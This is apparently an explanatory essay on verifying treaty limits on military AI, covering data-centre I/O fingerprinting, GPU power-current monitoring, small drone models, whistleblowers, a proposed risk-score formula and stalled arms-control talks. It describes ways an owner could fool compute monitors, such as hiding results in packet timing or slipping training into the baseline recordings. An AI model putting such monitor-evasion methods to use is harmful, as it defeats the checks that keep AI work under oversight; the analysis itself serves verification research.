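Some researchers are trying to detect undeclared work by monitoring the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that hashes all of this data. The inspector receives only the hashes and later picks some of them. The owner must then send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared calculation and checks that it gives the same output.

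If a thousandth of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The owner might also try to smuggle results out in the timing of the data packets or in unused parts of their labels. To prevent this, the gateway resends every packet at its own pace and overwrites the unused parts with random numbers that the two sides choose together. A splitter in the optical cable lets the owner confirm that only hashes reach the inspector.

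This is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would detect the results of secret work on their way out, but not the work itself, so someone would still have to stop employees from carrying results out on a memory stick.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested power monitoring by clamping a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 graphics processor and recording 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was running a small language model, and the forbidden work was training one. The detection software had learned only the pattern of the declared work and was designed to flag any other pattern. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false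 alarm in 8.8 hours.

Two earlier studies that Kimpson cites had instead taught their software to recognize AI training. They identified ordinary training with 97% and 98% accuracy but did much worse when it was disguised in certain ways. In one study, detection fell to 43%. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' conference papers presents that study as support for the international limits on AI training that the institute advocates.

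Kimpson's approach has a serious weakness of its own, because the inspector has to record the declared work on the owner's chip and the owner can cheat during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold made the software miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising any alarms that might have warned the inspector. Testing the software with a sample of undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it still caught that more than 99% of the time.

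The test also used a single chip and a small model, and the cheat didn't adapt to the detector as a state's engineers would. The result shows that an outside sensor can tell one kind of work from another under favourable conditions, but it is unknown whether that holds for thousands of chips and a determined opponent.

### A model that fits on one chip

These methods suit the largest models, which need buildings full of hardware. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to thousands of AI chips working for several months. Training a drone's recognition model, such as version 4.2, might occupy one chip for a month, while 5,000 chips running for three months do about 15,000 times as much work. A treaty that monitored only large installations would miss such a model. Monitoring every computer capable of training it would mean including universities, game studios and many private homes.

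Putting the sensor on the drone would not help much either. Like the radiation sensor Mittelsteadt suggested, it could miss a switch between versions 4.1 and 4.2. An autonomous mode might be even harder to detect, because turning it on could take one line of code that skips the wait for an officer's approval, which adds no measurable computing.

Large military systems are better suited to this kind of verification. A planning tool built on a leading language model runs in data centres, where inspectors could install network taps and power sensors. A treaty might therefore be able to verify limits on the AI that plans a campaign before it could verify limits on the AI in a small drone. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have mostly focused on systems like the drone rather than on planning tools.

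Human sources may be the best hope of finding small secret programmes, but these programmes also have the fewest people who could talk. If each person involved has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, at least one of 500 people would almost certainly report it, but the chance falls below 10% with ten people. MIRI calls protection for whistleblowers an easy first step, since it needs no new technology, but states that would punish a soldier for speaking to foreign inspectors are unlikely to offer it.

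### Proposals for an AI treaty

An article in Lawfare makes an optimistic case for a treaty between the United States and China. Each state would run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result was valid, without revealing the data. This addresses the fear of losing secrets well, but leaves open how the other state would know that the data described the real weapons.

Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, want disarmament treaties to regulate models' weights and the history of their training, because they believe that treaties built around physical weapons no longer work for AI. They propose to score the risk of each model as

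*R* = *α* log₁₀(*C*) + *β D* + *γ A*

Judging by the labels in the formula, *C* stands for computing, *D* for sensitive data and *A* for the model's independence, while *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each counts. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much computing adds only *α* to the score.

A formula like this suits a zero-knowledge proof. A state could commit to *C*, *D* and *A* and prove that *R* was below a limit without revealing any of them, and because the calculation is so short, the proof might take milliseconds. But the proof would show only that the state's figures satisfy the formula. To check *C*, the other side would need evidence about the whole training run, and to check *A*, it would have to judge how the weapon behaves.

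Negotiators would also have to agree on *α*, *β* and *γ*. A state with the most advanced chips would want computing to count for little, and a state with large fleets of autonomous drones would want independence to count for little. The formula makes these disagreements explicit, which may help, but it doesn't settle them. It also scores each model without considering where or how widely it is deployed. A modest recognition model in 10,000 armed drones could do more harm than a much larger one in an office.

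### The state of the talks

States have shown little recent interest in verified agreements of any kind. According to AMC Insights (2026), they concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The United States and Russia abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

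Better technology alone may not reverse this. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and they disagreed about other matters too. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from its own territory or from aircraft and satellites, but they did not ban underground tests. A first agreement on military AI might similarly cover only what states can already check, such as records of attacks with registered weapons.

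The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. In 2026 the government experts there were still seeking a mandate to negotiate, and verification will remain a secondary issue until they decide what to ban.

Russia has consistently opposed a binding treaty in these talks, arguing that existing law is enough. The United States has also resisted one, preferring voluntary principles, and its January 2026 strategy for military AI stresses speed and the removal of barriers. China has called for a ban, but its 2018 position paper defined the weapons so narrowly that few would qualify. Among other things, they would have to be impossible to stop once activated and able to learn on their own beyond what humans expect.

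These positions would require different proofs. Under a rule like Gubrud and Altmann's, a state would have to show that a person chose the target and ordered the attack. Under China's definition, a drone that chose its own targets would be legal as long as someone could call it off, so the state would need to prove only that the drone obeys a command to stop. A sealed record of an attack couldn't prove this if nobody had tried to stop the attack. Inspectors would have to test the drone and then make sure the military didn't change the drone's software after they left.
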